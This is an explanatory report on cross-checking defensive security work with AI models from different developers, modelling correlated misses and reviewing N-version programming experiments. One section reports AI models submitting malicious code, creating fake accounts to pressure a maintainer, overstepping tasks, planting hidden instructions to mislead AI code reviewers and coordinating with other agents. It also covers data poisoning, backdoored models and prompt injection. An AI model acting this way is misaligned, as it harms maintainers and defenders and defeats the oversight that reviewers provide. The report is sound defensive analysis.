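# Defending computer systems with AI models from different developers as protection against correlated failure

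## Why a single defending model is a risk, and the case for using several

A defending model is an AI model that people use to protect computer systems. It searches programs for security flaws, writes patches, reviews code changes before they go into use, or sorts the alerts that monitoring tools raise. Specialists used to do most of this work themselves, but in 2026 they hand a growing part of it to models trained by a few developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

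An organisation can easily end up using one model for all of these jobs. The model that wrote a patch then also approves it, and any flaw in the model is present at every step. One remedy is cross-checking, in which a model from another developer examines the work or redoes it from scratch. How far that lowers the risk depends on statistics, on how developers make their models, and on what the models might do if they were not on the defender's side.

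### What defending models do

Finding flaws is the job with the best public record. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched real open-source software, without human help, for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems found 54 of them and patched most of those, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, and patched 11 of them.

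By May 2026 companies were reporting similar finds in their own products. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that usually discovers five to ten bugs a month, found 75 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Microsoft found 16 new vulnerabilities in the networking and authentication parts of Windows, using a system that runs on several models. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, got much less from Anthropic's Mythos, which found one minor bug in curl's code and also produced several false alarms and an issue that the project judged insignificant. Part of the difference may be that people have been searching curl's code for bugs for decades. Palo Alto Networks got false alarms too. About 30% of the reports were wrong at first, but the rate fell as the company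 adapted the model to the systems it was searching.

Less has been published about using models to watch for intruders. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI models that may be untrustworthy, proposes one arrangement in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. Every command an employee types would first go to a model, along with its context. The model would allow ordinary commands and flag doubtful ones for later review. It would block very suspicious ones and alert a colleague. Models could also investigate the many automatic alerts that human staff never have time to check. This is a proposal rather than current practice, but it shows how much a company could come to rely on one model's judgement.

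### Three ways a defending model can fail

In the most ordinary failure, the model reads flawed code and mistakenly passes it as sound. Some of these misses look almost arbitrary. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, renaming things in a program changed GPT-4's verdict on it in about one case in six, though GPT-4 is an old model and the figure may not apply to its successors. Independently of that result, Ghanem argues that a model tends to write a flaw because the flawed code resembles normal code in its training data, and that the same resemblance makes the model likely to pass the code in review. If that is right, a model will be especially likely to miss its own mistakes when it reviews code. Ghanem labels part of this argument a hypothesis. Researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of generated programs and between models that judge one another, but nobody has yet measured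 them across writing, defending and testing together.

A defending model can also fail because someone has compromised it. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, by the security engineer Rescorla (2026), lists the parties who could do this. The company that supplies the model could make it give false answers. Whoever controls a source of training data could contaminate that data. An outsider could also plant instructions in material the model will read while working, without altering the model itself, an attack known as prompt injection. When the model reviews code, that material includes the code itself, which the attacker may have written.

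An attacker can corrupt a model by tampering with very little of its training data. Ghanem describes work by Schuster and colleagues, who used a handful of crafted files to steer a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions, and could target one particular project. In another experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs whenever a certain trigger appeared, and the behaviour persisted after later safety training. A defender would have trouble noticing such a model, because it can do well on every ordinary test and fail only where the attacker wants it to. Its average miss rate (the share of real flaws it fails to report) is therefore almost useless for judging the danger.

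A model may also act against the people relying on it even though nobody has tampered with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that during one of the Institute's tests of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted. In later simulations by the Institute's researchers, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60% of runs, while the newer Claude models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted one in 32% of runs, up from 7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Claude models also remarked more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, so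 the Institute cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The incident is fair evidence that a capable model will sometimes deceive human reviewers without anyone telling it to. It is weaker evidence that a model would turn on the organisation it works for, because Mythos 5 targeted strangers, not its users, and seems to have been trying to finish the exercise it had been set. The conditions were also unusual, since the testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Even so, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 overstepped its task. The incident still matters for defence because Anthropic offers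 Mythos 5, by invitation, through a programme called Project Glasswing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the programme exists for defensive security work.

Plans for using AI in security can leave this possibility out. Redwood Research's sketch explicitly assumes that the models are not trying to subvert the security measures. Its author adds that anyone worried that they might be will need further precautions, mostly sting operations.

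### Common-mode failure

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several safeguards fail together, on the same case or from the same cause. Layering safeguards usually helps because one has a fair chance of catching a fault that another misses. A common cause removes that chance, even though a diagram of the system would still show every safeguard in place.

A defensive product caused one of the largest correlated failures on record. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intrusions. Falcon runs at the innermost level of Windows, so when it crashed, the whole computer crashed too. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could receive a corrected update, so staff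 had to repair them by hand. A spare Windows server did not help if it also ran Falcon. Apple and Linux machines running CrowdStrike's software kept working.

No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike had an automatic validator meant to stop bad updates. The company's August 2024 analysis explained why the validator let this one through. The new detection rules expected 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The validator was built on the same wrong assumption that there would be 21, so it did not catch the error.

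That detail resembles the problem with defending models more closely than the millions of crashed computers do. Suppose a model wrongly treats a library function as one that cleans up dangerous input before passing it on. It writes a patch that relies on the function, then reviews and approves the patch. When asked for tests, it writes none that send dangerous input through the function, because it treats that input as already handled. The organisation now has a patch, a review and a set of passing tests that all depend on the same mistake. Unlike the CrowdStrike crash, which everyone noticed within minutes, this failure goes unnoticed until someone exploits it.

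Splitting the work between separate teams does not solve this problem if the teams use the same model. Ghanem raises this objection to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, under which the checkers should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the people who built the system. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots because they license the same model.

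The CrowdStrike outage also suggests that variety limits how far one failure spreads. Had the affected organisations used a wider mix of security products, fewer of them would have gone down on the same morning. This benefit does not require any product to examine another's output. It is therefore distinct from cross-checking, in which two models examine the same code in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. Cross-checking is more demanding because the models have to differ on the particular case they are examining.

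### The case for several developers

The argument for cross-checking with models from different developers rests on four premises.

1. Separate checkers help to the extent that they fail on different cases.
2. Models from different developers do fail on different cases.
3. Cross-checking turns that difference into flaws caught.
4. The models will not act together against the people relying on them.

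The argument needs all of its premises. A company might have one developer's model review each patch and then give the same patch to a rival developer's model. If the two models overlook the same flaws, the second review adds nothing. If they overlook different flaws but nobody acts on the second model's reports, perhaps because most of them are false alarms, the flaws stay in the code. And if both models were disposed to leave a particular flaw in place, using different developers would not help, since each model could recognise the flaw and not report it. Premise 1 connects the others because it explains why differences between models matter at all.

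How much each premise matters depends on the kind of failure. Against honest misses, the company needs the first three, and the fourth is barely relevant. Against a compromised model, protection depends largely on how the attacker got in. A corrupt employee at one developer has no control over the other developer's model. But a poisoned file on the public web can affect both models if both developers collected it for training, and instructions hidden in the code under review will reach both because both have to read the code. Against hostile models, protection depends entirely on the fourth premise.

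Few people dispute premise 1, but people often add a stronger, less secure assumption that checkers who work separately also fail independently, so that one checker's miss makes another's no more likely. Software engineers have had reason to doubt this since the 1980s, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programmers working separately made mistakes on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

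The strongest doubts about Premise 2 come from people who study errors in software and in AI models. Ghanem calls the fact that two models come from different vendors weak evidence of independence, because developers train on much the same public code and some models descend from a common ancestor. His framework still requires that the model checking a piece of work differ from the one that produced it. In his view, it is reasonable to guess at first that models from different developers will fail independently, but defenders should measure how often a given pair fails together, and measure again whenever a developer updates either model.

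Security professionals tend to worry more about premise 3. The networking company Cisco, in a guide that Axios quotes, describes models' claims about vulnerabilities as fluent, plausible and "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless." A second model can help weed out the first one's false alarms, but it can also add its own, and when the two disagree someone has to find out which is right. That takes time from the skilled people whose shortage made the models attractive in the first place. Results can settle this doubt, and there is already some experience to draw on because several companies run more than one model over their code.

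People's views of Premise 4 depend on what they expect of AI in general. Those who see a model as a tool with faults find the premise almost too obvious to state. Researchers who take seriously the idea that models could pursue their own aims consider it the premise most likely to make the argument fail. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers a company whose many AI workers are conspiring against it, and asks how much worse things get if those workers also write the code that is supposed to contain them. The scenario concerns AI agents inside a single company. For it to apply to models trained by rival companies, those models would also need a common interest and a way to agree on a plan, possibly without exchanging messages.

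The cooperation testers have actually seen is cruder. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in the July 2026 runs, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents on that challenge found the messages and used them. Mythos 5 was also behind 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that the Institute catalogued. This tells us little about secret cooperation between different developers' models, but it does mean that agents running separately can end up working together when they share a public website, even if nobody set them up as a team.

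The same runs suggest that a hostile model could defeat a cross-check without the second model's cooperation. Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of eight further runs Anthropic examined, the instructions were meant to steer an AI code reviewer. If a hostile model can mislead its checker, the cross-check fails at premise 3 even if premise 4 is true and the second model is entirely on the defender's side.

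## What independence means and how much a second checker adds

Suppose a defender knows that each of two checkers misses 10% of flaws. If Premise 1 is right, the two together could miss anywhere from none of the flaws to 10% of them.

People often estimate how often two checkers will both miss by assuming that they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. The joint miss rate is then the product of the separate rates, so two checkers that each miss 10% would both miss 1%. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, warn that engineers can seldom support the very low failure rates that make this assumption attractive. In their example, an engineer could claim that two systems that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together only once in a million. They attribute part of the confusion to the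 word "independent", which early writers on fault-tolerant software applied to the teams, to the versions those teams built, and to the way they hoped the versions would fail. Only the last use has a formal definition.

### Independence given the flaw

A weaker condition, independence given the flaw, is much easier to meet. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a checker that examines the same function many times will miss a particular flaw, such as a missing length check, in some share of the runs. This share is a(f) for checker A and b(f) for checker B, where f is the flaw. The checkers are independent given the flaw if knowing whether A missed it in one run doesn't help predict whether B will miss it. The chance that both miss it is then a(f) × b(f).

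Models that run separately should come close to meeting this condition, but they would violate it if B read A's report before examining the code. Ghanem makes the same point about human reviewers, who are no longer independent of the machine if they read its verdict before forming a view.

Checkers can be independent on every single flaw without being independent overall. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent overall, both would land tails in 25% of trials. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 16% and 36%. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on one makes it slightly more likely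 that the condition favours tails, which raises the odds of tails on the other.

Language models show the same pattern much more strongly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines small models that make rough numerical estimates. For any given question, the errors of separate runs were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.010 and +0.032. But when the study averaged each model's errors on each question and compared the models in pairs, the correlation was 0.827, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme questions. Errors can therefore be almost independent on each question but strongly dependent across questions. Estimating quantities is a different task from finding security flaws, though, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the correlation.

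### Deriving the joint miss rate

Eckhardt and Lee studied how often separately written versions of a program would fail on the same input. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by running several such versions at once. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to the search for flaws, treating a flaw as the input and a checker that misses it as a program that fails.

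The functions a(f) and b(f) are called difficulty functions, because they record how hard each flaw is for each checker. Let p be the average of a(f) over all the flaws that the checkers will meet, which is simply A's miss rate, and let q be B's. For any one flaw, A's difficulty differs from its average by some amount u(f), and B's by v(f):

a(f) = p + u(f)  and  b(f) = q + v(f)

If the checkers are independent given the flaw, the chance that both miss it is the product:

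a(f) × b(f) = pq + p·v(f) + q·u(f) + u(f)·v(f)

To get the joint miss rate, average this over all the flaws. Deviations from an average themselves average out to zero, so the two middle terms vanish:

joint miss rate = pq + average of u(f)·v(f)

Independence predicts the product pq. The remaining term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions. It is positive when the same flaws are hard for both checkers, because u(f) and v(f) are then mostly both positive on the hard flaws and both negative on the easy ones.

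Eckhardt and Lee use only one difficulty function, because they treat all the programs as random picks from a single population. That makes u(f) and v(f) the same, so the extra term becomes the average of u(f)², which is a variance and cannot be negative. Two checkers with the same difficulty function can therefore never do better than independence, and they match it only if every flaw is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low miss rate doesn't help, because the extra term depends on how much the difficulty varies.

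Some security flaws are harder for AI models to find than others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in real projects. In the version that supplied context, every model found 21 of the vulnerabilities and no model found 11 others, nine of which were in C programs. Individual models found between 71% and 100% of the flaws in JavaScript code and between 16% and 62% of those in C.

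### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of flaws are easy, and a checker misses them 2% of the time. The other 10% are hard, and it misses those 82% of the time. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%. Now add a second checker with exactly the same difficulty function. Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. The true rate is

0.9 × (0.02)² + 0.1 × (0.82)² = 0.00036 + 0.06724 = 6.76%

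The second checker therefore catches only about a third of the flaws the first one missed, whereas an independent checker would catch nine tenths. The first checker has already caught most of the easy flaws, so 82% of the ones it missed are hard, and the second checker will probably miss those too.

Over 99% of the flaws that slip past two checkers are hard, so a third checker of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only to 5.51%, where independence predicts 0.1%. The defender would need twelve checkers to reach the 1% that independence predicts for two. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in an example where a group of programs takes a majority vote. With the variation in difficulty that they assumed, the group needed seventeen programs to reach a reliability target that five would have reached if they failed independently.

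All of this assumes that the defender acts on a flaw if even one checker reports it. That policy takes a lot of work when there are many false alarms, so a defender might prefer to act only when at least two of three checkers agree. In the example, this removes nearly all the benefit of adding checkers. At least two of the three miss a hard flaw 91% of the time, which is more often than a single checker does, and the overall miss rate is 9.25%, barely below the 10% for one checker. Requiring three of five checkers to agree raises it to 9.57%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that on any case that more than half of the population of checkers gets wrong, a larger majority vote makes the wrong result more likely.

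### Checkers that struggle with different flaws

The case for using different developers' models depends on the models having different difficulty functions. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows for this by replacing the variance in the formula with a covariance, which can be negative. If the flaws that are hard for A are easy for B, and the reverse, the pair does better than it would if A and B failed independently.

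Change the example so that each checker has its own 10% of hard flaws, with no overlap. The miss rates for easy and hard flaws stay as they were, so each checker still misses 10% overall. Now 80% of flaws are easy for both, and on each of the remaining 20% one checker is strong and the other weak. The joint miss rate is

0.8 × (0.02)² + 0.2 × (0.82 × 0.02) = 0.00032 + 0.00328 = 0.36%

That is about a third of the rate expected if the checkers were independent, and roughly a nineteenth of the rate when the same flaws are hard for both. Real pairs will usually fall between these extremes. If each checker's miss rates stay the same, the result depends only on how many of A's hard flaws are also hard for B.

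| Share of A's hard flaws that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate ÷ rate predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36% | 0.36 |
| One in ten | 1.00% | 1.00 |
| Half | 3.56% | 3.56 |
| All | 6.76% | 6.76 |

Independence is a demanding standard. It requires that a flaw that is hard for A be no more likely than any other flaw to be hard for B, which here means that only one in ten of A's hard flaws can be hard for both. Even if two models differed on half of their hard flaws, the number of flaws that both missed would be three and a half times what independence predicts, though only about half the number missed by two runs of the same model.

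This last comparison holds quite generally. A mixed pair never misses more than the average of what two runs of A would miss and what two runs of B would miss. This is because the average of (a(f) − b(f))² cannot be negative, and multiplying it out shows that the average of a(f) × b(f) is at most halfway between the averages of a(f)² and b(f)². If two runs of A would miss as many flaws as two runs of B, running each model once misses no more, and misses fewer unless their difficulty functions are identical. Littlewood and colleagues use a result of this kind to argue for spreading effort across different methods of finding flaws. This result is the firmest theoretical support for cross-checking with another developer's model, since it doesn't require the models to fail independently.

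The benefit of using a different second model depends on that model being about as good as the first. For example, a weak checker might miss 70% of easy flaws and 70% of hard ones. Its miss rate doesn't vary with the flaw, so the covariance is zero and its failures are independent of A's. Pairing it with A in the worked example gives a joint miss rate of 7%, slightly worse than the 6.76% from running A twice. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same trade-off for intrusion detectors, the tools that watch a network for attacks. The best pair may be neither the two best detectors on the market nor the two most different ones.

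### A property of a pair and a class of flaw

The covariance involves two difficulty functions, so no single model or company can be independent by itself. The covariance also depends on which flaws are included in the average. In the worked example, the two similar checkers fail together 6.76 times as often as independence predicts. Among the hard flaws alone, the same two checkers are independent, because every flaw in that class has the same difficulty. They still miss 67% of those flaws together, so independence within a class does not guarantee that the pair is good at finding flaws of that class.

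Data from Littlewood and colleagues show how much the benefit of combining two human checks can vary between programs. Students searched two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted flaws. Twenty-seven read the code, and thirty-six tested it by running it. For each flaw, the researchers recorded the share of students who missed it with each method. Multiplying the two shares and averaging over the flaws gives the proportion of flaws that one reader and one tester would be expected to miss together. This was 19.9% in one program, compared with 19.4% if the methods were independent, and 17.9% in the other, compared with 21.7%. The combination was therefore slightly worse than independent on the first program and clearly better on the second. With only eight flaws in each program, the difference may be partly due to chance, and the calculation assumes that a reader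 and a tester miss any given flaw independently. Still, the methods differed widely on some flaws. In the second program, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed one flaw, while 81% of readers and 28% of testers missed another.

The type of flaw explained part of the pattern. Four of the sixteen flaws involved the labels that the programs used for train routes. Code readers missed these 70% of the time and testers only 29%. On the other twelve, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. With figures like these, a defender can limit the estimated share of flaws that both methods miss without assuming independence, because a pair cannot miss more flaws of any type than its better member does. Here the limit is 32% of all flaws, compared with the 43% that code reading alone missed. Littlewood and Strigini propose the same kind of limit for intrusion detectors, and urge people who test them to report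 results by type of attack instead of one overall average.

Their reason applies especially to security. The formula averages over the cases that the checkers will meet, and an attacker has some control over which cases those are. If an attacker who can slip code into a project learns to use only flaws from the hard class, the joint miss rate rises from 6.76% to 67% without any change in either model.

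Eckhardt and Lee's result describes the average over many random picks from a population of programs, whereas a company has one specific pair. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) show that the covariance formula also holds for two specific programs whose behaviour on every input is known, but stress that a particular pair can be much better or worse than the average. A study finding that models from two developers are nearly independent on average is therefore only a rough guide for a defender choosing one model from each.

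### The coincident-failure ratio

The final column of the table above gives the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence would give. A ratio of 1 means that the failures are independent. Above 1 they are correlated, and below 1 the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this ratio the dependency factor and reports values far above and far below 1 for pairs of faults in reactor protection programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 429 coincident failures where independence predicted about 115, a ratio of 3.7.

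Ghanem adapts the ratio to a situation that matters a good deal for defending models, in which one model writes code and another verifies it. Here a joint failure means that the builder introduces a flaw and the verifier then misses it. The ratio is

share of cases in which a flaw escapes ÷ (builder's flaw rate × verifier's miss rate on other flaws)

The "other flaws" are ones that somebody plants without using the builder. Suppose the builder writes 1,000 patches and 200 of them contain a flaw. The verifier misses 10% of planted flaws, so about 20 of the builder's flaws would escape if it missed them at the same rate. If 60 escape instead, the ratio is 3, which is the verifier's 30% miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its 10% miss rate on planted ones.

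Measuring a verifier's miss rate separately on the builder's flaws and on other builders' flaws helps distinguish general weakness from blind spots it shares with the builder. If it misses 30% of both, it is weak, and a better verifier from any source would help. If it misses 30% of this builder's flaws but only 10% of others', it seems to share the builder's blind spots and might do well checking other builders' code.

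The second conclusion may not hold, because the planted flaws may just be easier to find. A capable builder avoids obvious mistakes, so the flaws it leaves tend to be subtle, and any verifier would miss more of them. A defender can test for this by giving both sets of flaws to a verifier from another developer. If it also misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the builder's flaws are probably just harder to find, and switching verifiers won't help.

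Research on model errors in general also shows that whether two models count as correlated depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) analysed the answers of 72 language models to questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. The models' errors looked strongly correlated, but much of the correlation disappeared once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. The unadjusted figure is the right one for estimating how many flaws will escape, since a flaw that both models miss stays in the code whatever the reason. The adjusted figure helps a defender decide what to do next. If most joint misses come from flaws that are hard for every model, the defender needs a different kind of check more than another developer's model.

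Ratios are also easy to misread because the highest possible ratio depends on the miss rates. Two checkers can never jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two miss rates. The maximum is 10 for checkers that each miss 10% of flaws and 2 for checkers that each miss half. In the second case, a ratio of 1.9 looks mild but would mean that the checkers miss almost exactly the same flaws. When failures are rare, the ratio can be very large. In a small constructed example from a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair on 0.37%, which is about 110 times as often as independence predicts for the pair. It therefore makes sense to report the joint miss rate next to the ratio.

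### Checkers that disagree often but miss the same serious flaws

When a defender runs two models over the same code, their reports will often differ. This is some evidence that each model catches flaws the other misses, but two models can disagree constantly and still both miss the same dangerous flaws.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, 950 are minor and 50 are serious. Two models each miss 190 minor flaws, with no overlap, and both miss the same 40 serious ones. They disagree on 380 flaws, and each has an overall miss rate of 23%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 5.3% of the flaws. The observed rate is 4%, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of 0.76. The pair therefore scores better than independence, even though the second model catches none of the serious flaws that the first one misses.

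For serious flaws alone, each model misses 80%. If their misses were independent, 64% of these flaws would get past both models, but the observed share is 80%, which gives a ratio of 1.25. This is the largest ratio possible with miss rates this high, so its small size understates the problem.

Another remedy is to weight flaws by their consequences instead of counting them all equally. In their work on finding flaws, Littlewood and colleagues weight each flaw by how often it would make the program fail in use, because a method can be very good at finding flaws that hardly ever cause trouble. The same calculation works with estimated damage. If each serious flaw counts as much as 100 minor ones, the first model leaves 70% of the potential damage in the code, and adding the second reduces this only to 67%. The weighted ratio is 1.36, so the pair no longer appears to do better than independent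 checkers would.

Choosing the weights is harder in security than in railway signalling. Engineers can estimate how often the conditions that trigger an ordinary fault will arise. An attacker looks for those conditions, and may need only one of the 40 flaws that both models missed. If attackers can run the same two models, they can also find out which kinds of flaw neither reports.

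## N-version programming: human programmers and coding agents

Once we know which cases are hard for each of two checkers, the covariance formula gives the rate at which both will fail. But only experiments can show whether separately made software fails on different cases. Engineers have run such experiments since the late 1970s on N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system runs all the versions side by side. In 2026, researchers repeated the best-known of these experiments with AI models as the programmers.

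### Why voting was supposed to work

In an N-version system, a small program called a voter collects the versions' outputs and passes on the one that most of them gave. Engineers borrowed the arrangement from hardware, where three identical circuits protect against a fault in one of them because physical faults occur at random. Identical copies of a program give no such protection. Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, pointed out that copying software also copies its faults. The versions had to differ, so separate teams wrote them without discussing the work.

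Suppose that each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand. The vote can go wrong only where at least two of them fail on the same input. If they fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

or about three in a million. With five versions, three have to fail together, and the rate drops to about one in a hundred million. Showing by testing alone that a single program was that reliable would take hundreds of millions of test runs.

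Some engineers used this arithmetic to propose accepting less reliable versions and relying on the vote, and even buying programs by mail order from hobbyists, as Knight and Leveson mention in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Some safety-critical systems already used two versions. Airbus ran the slats and flaps of its A310 on two separately written programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways turned signals around Gothenburg red when two programs gave different results.

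Other engineers wanted to test a program by running it and a second version on a large number of inputs and treating every output on which the two agreed as correct, which saved them from working out the right answers. An organisation that accepts a patch because two models approved it relies on agreement in the same way. Both methods miss exactly those mistakes that the two versions or models have in common.

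### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks them against 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They had also removed ambiguities that an earlier project had exposed in the specification.

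To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter the same faults out of every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's. The reference program had already been through several million tests.

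Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if they failed independently. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post from 2026, puts this at about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

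The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities, so contact between classmates cannot explain them. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

Many of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. One condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code.

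About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove each programmer's individual slips and leave the shared misconceptions. Bishop reviews an experiment on reactor software that fits the second explanation. Faults in the specification, which every team worked from, made up 12 of the 104 faults found at first, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. A defender who runs routine tests before bringing in AI reviewers may likewise find that the remaining flaws are the ones programmers and reviewers tend to share.

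### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested their own "casual programming process" and not N-version programming. In their view, the task was too small, the students had worked alone on a class project with no common standards, and 200 tests were far too few for critical software. They also said experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced a different result. In one, six teams wrote flight-control software and removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

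In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not analysed whether programs failed on the same input, which is what independence concerns. The 200 tests were only an entry check, since the students had already done their own testing. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, well below the rates in those earlier UCLA experiments that reported them. Knight and Leveson's specification was short because it left out all advice on how to write the program. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which Knight and Leveson thought had left the teams little room to write different programs.

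The evidence supports the finding that separately written programs do not fail independently. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics of that finding, tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and got the same result. The critics' claim that good working methods reduce shared faults has better support. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control project, with a stricter process and much heavier testing, 11 of 12 versions had no known faults by the end. In a three-version system, two fault-free versions will outvote a faulty third whether or not failures are independent.

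Bishop also gives a reason the size of the 1986 result may not be typical. The anti-missile program combines many of its conditions with "or", so an error in one condition affects the output only when the others are false. Since all the programs receive the same input, their hidden errors tend to surface together. Bishop estimates that this could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, even if the underlying errors were unrelated. This effect doesn't explain why several students forgot the same case.

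### Voting without independence

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, accepted that versions fail together but argued that paying three teams and voting on their programs' outputs was still a better use of money than spending the same budget on one excellent program. In the 1986 data, the average trio of programs failed 19 times less often than the average single program, and Hatton thought even the best development methods of the day could not improve a single program by that much.

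Voting made failures much rarer, but it would have helped far more if the programs had failed independently. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published, the average trio would then have failed about once in a million inputs, some 640 times less often than a single program. It actually failed about 37 times in a million.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, showed that leaving out the worst program cuts even the lower figure from a 19-fold gain to an 11-fold one. They also questioned Hatton's assumption that the gain grows as the versions improve. The 1986 data mostly support it, but the NASA data suggest the opposite. In one test condition, where single programs failed 0.6% of the time, trios failed 64 times less often. In another, where single programs failed only 0.004% of the time, trios failed about half as often. Littlewood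 and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which pattern a given project will follow.

The computer scientist Lui Sha took the opposite side from Hatton in 2001. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha asked how best to divide limited development time and concluded that putting all of it into one version is almost always better than splitting it among three. Coding agents change this debate because an extra version now costs very little. A defender still has to decide whether to mix several models or rely on the best one.

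### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI models that can write files, run programs and correct their own work. They used 23 models through five tools: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, Cursor, and OpenCode, which ran models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each model wrote the program once in each of three languages, Python, Rust and Pascal, which made 69 configurations.

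Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed on the million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Nearly all of these joint failures seem to come from one mistake. The published counts for pairs and trios fit together exactly if 18 of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same 419 inputs, two others failed together on ten other inputs, and one failed only on inputs that no other program failed on. Changing the programming language did not help. The Python programs alone had 419 joint failures, as did the Rust programs and the Pascal programs, although only 24, 5 and 3, respectively, would be expected if the programs failed independently.

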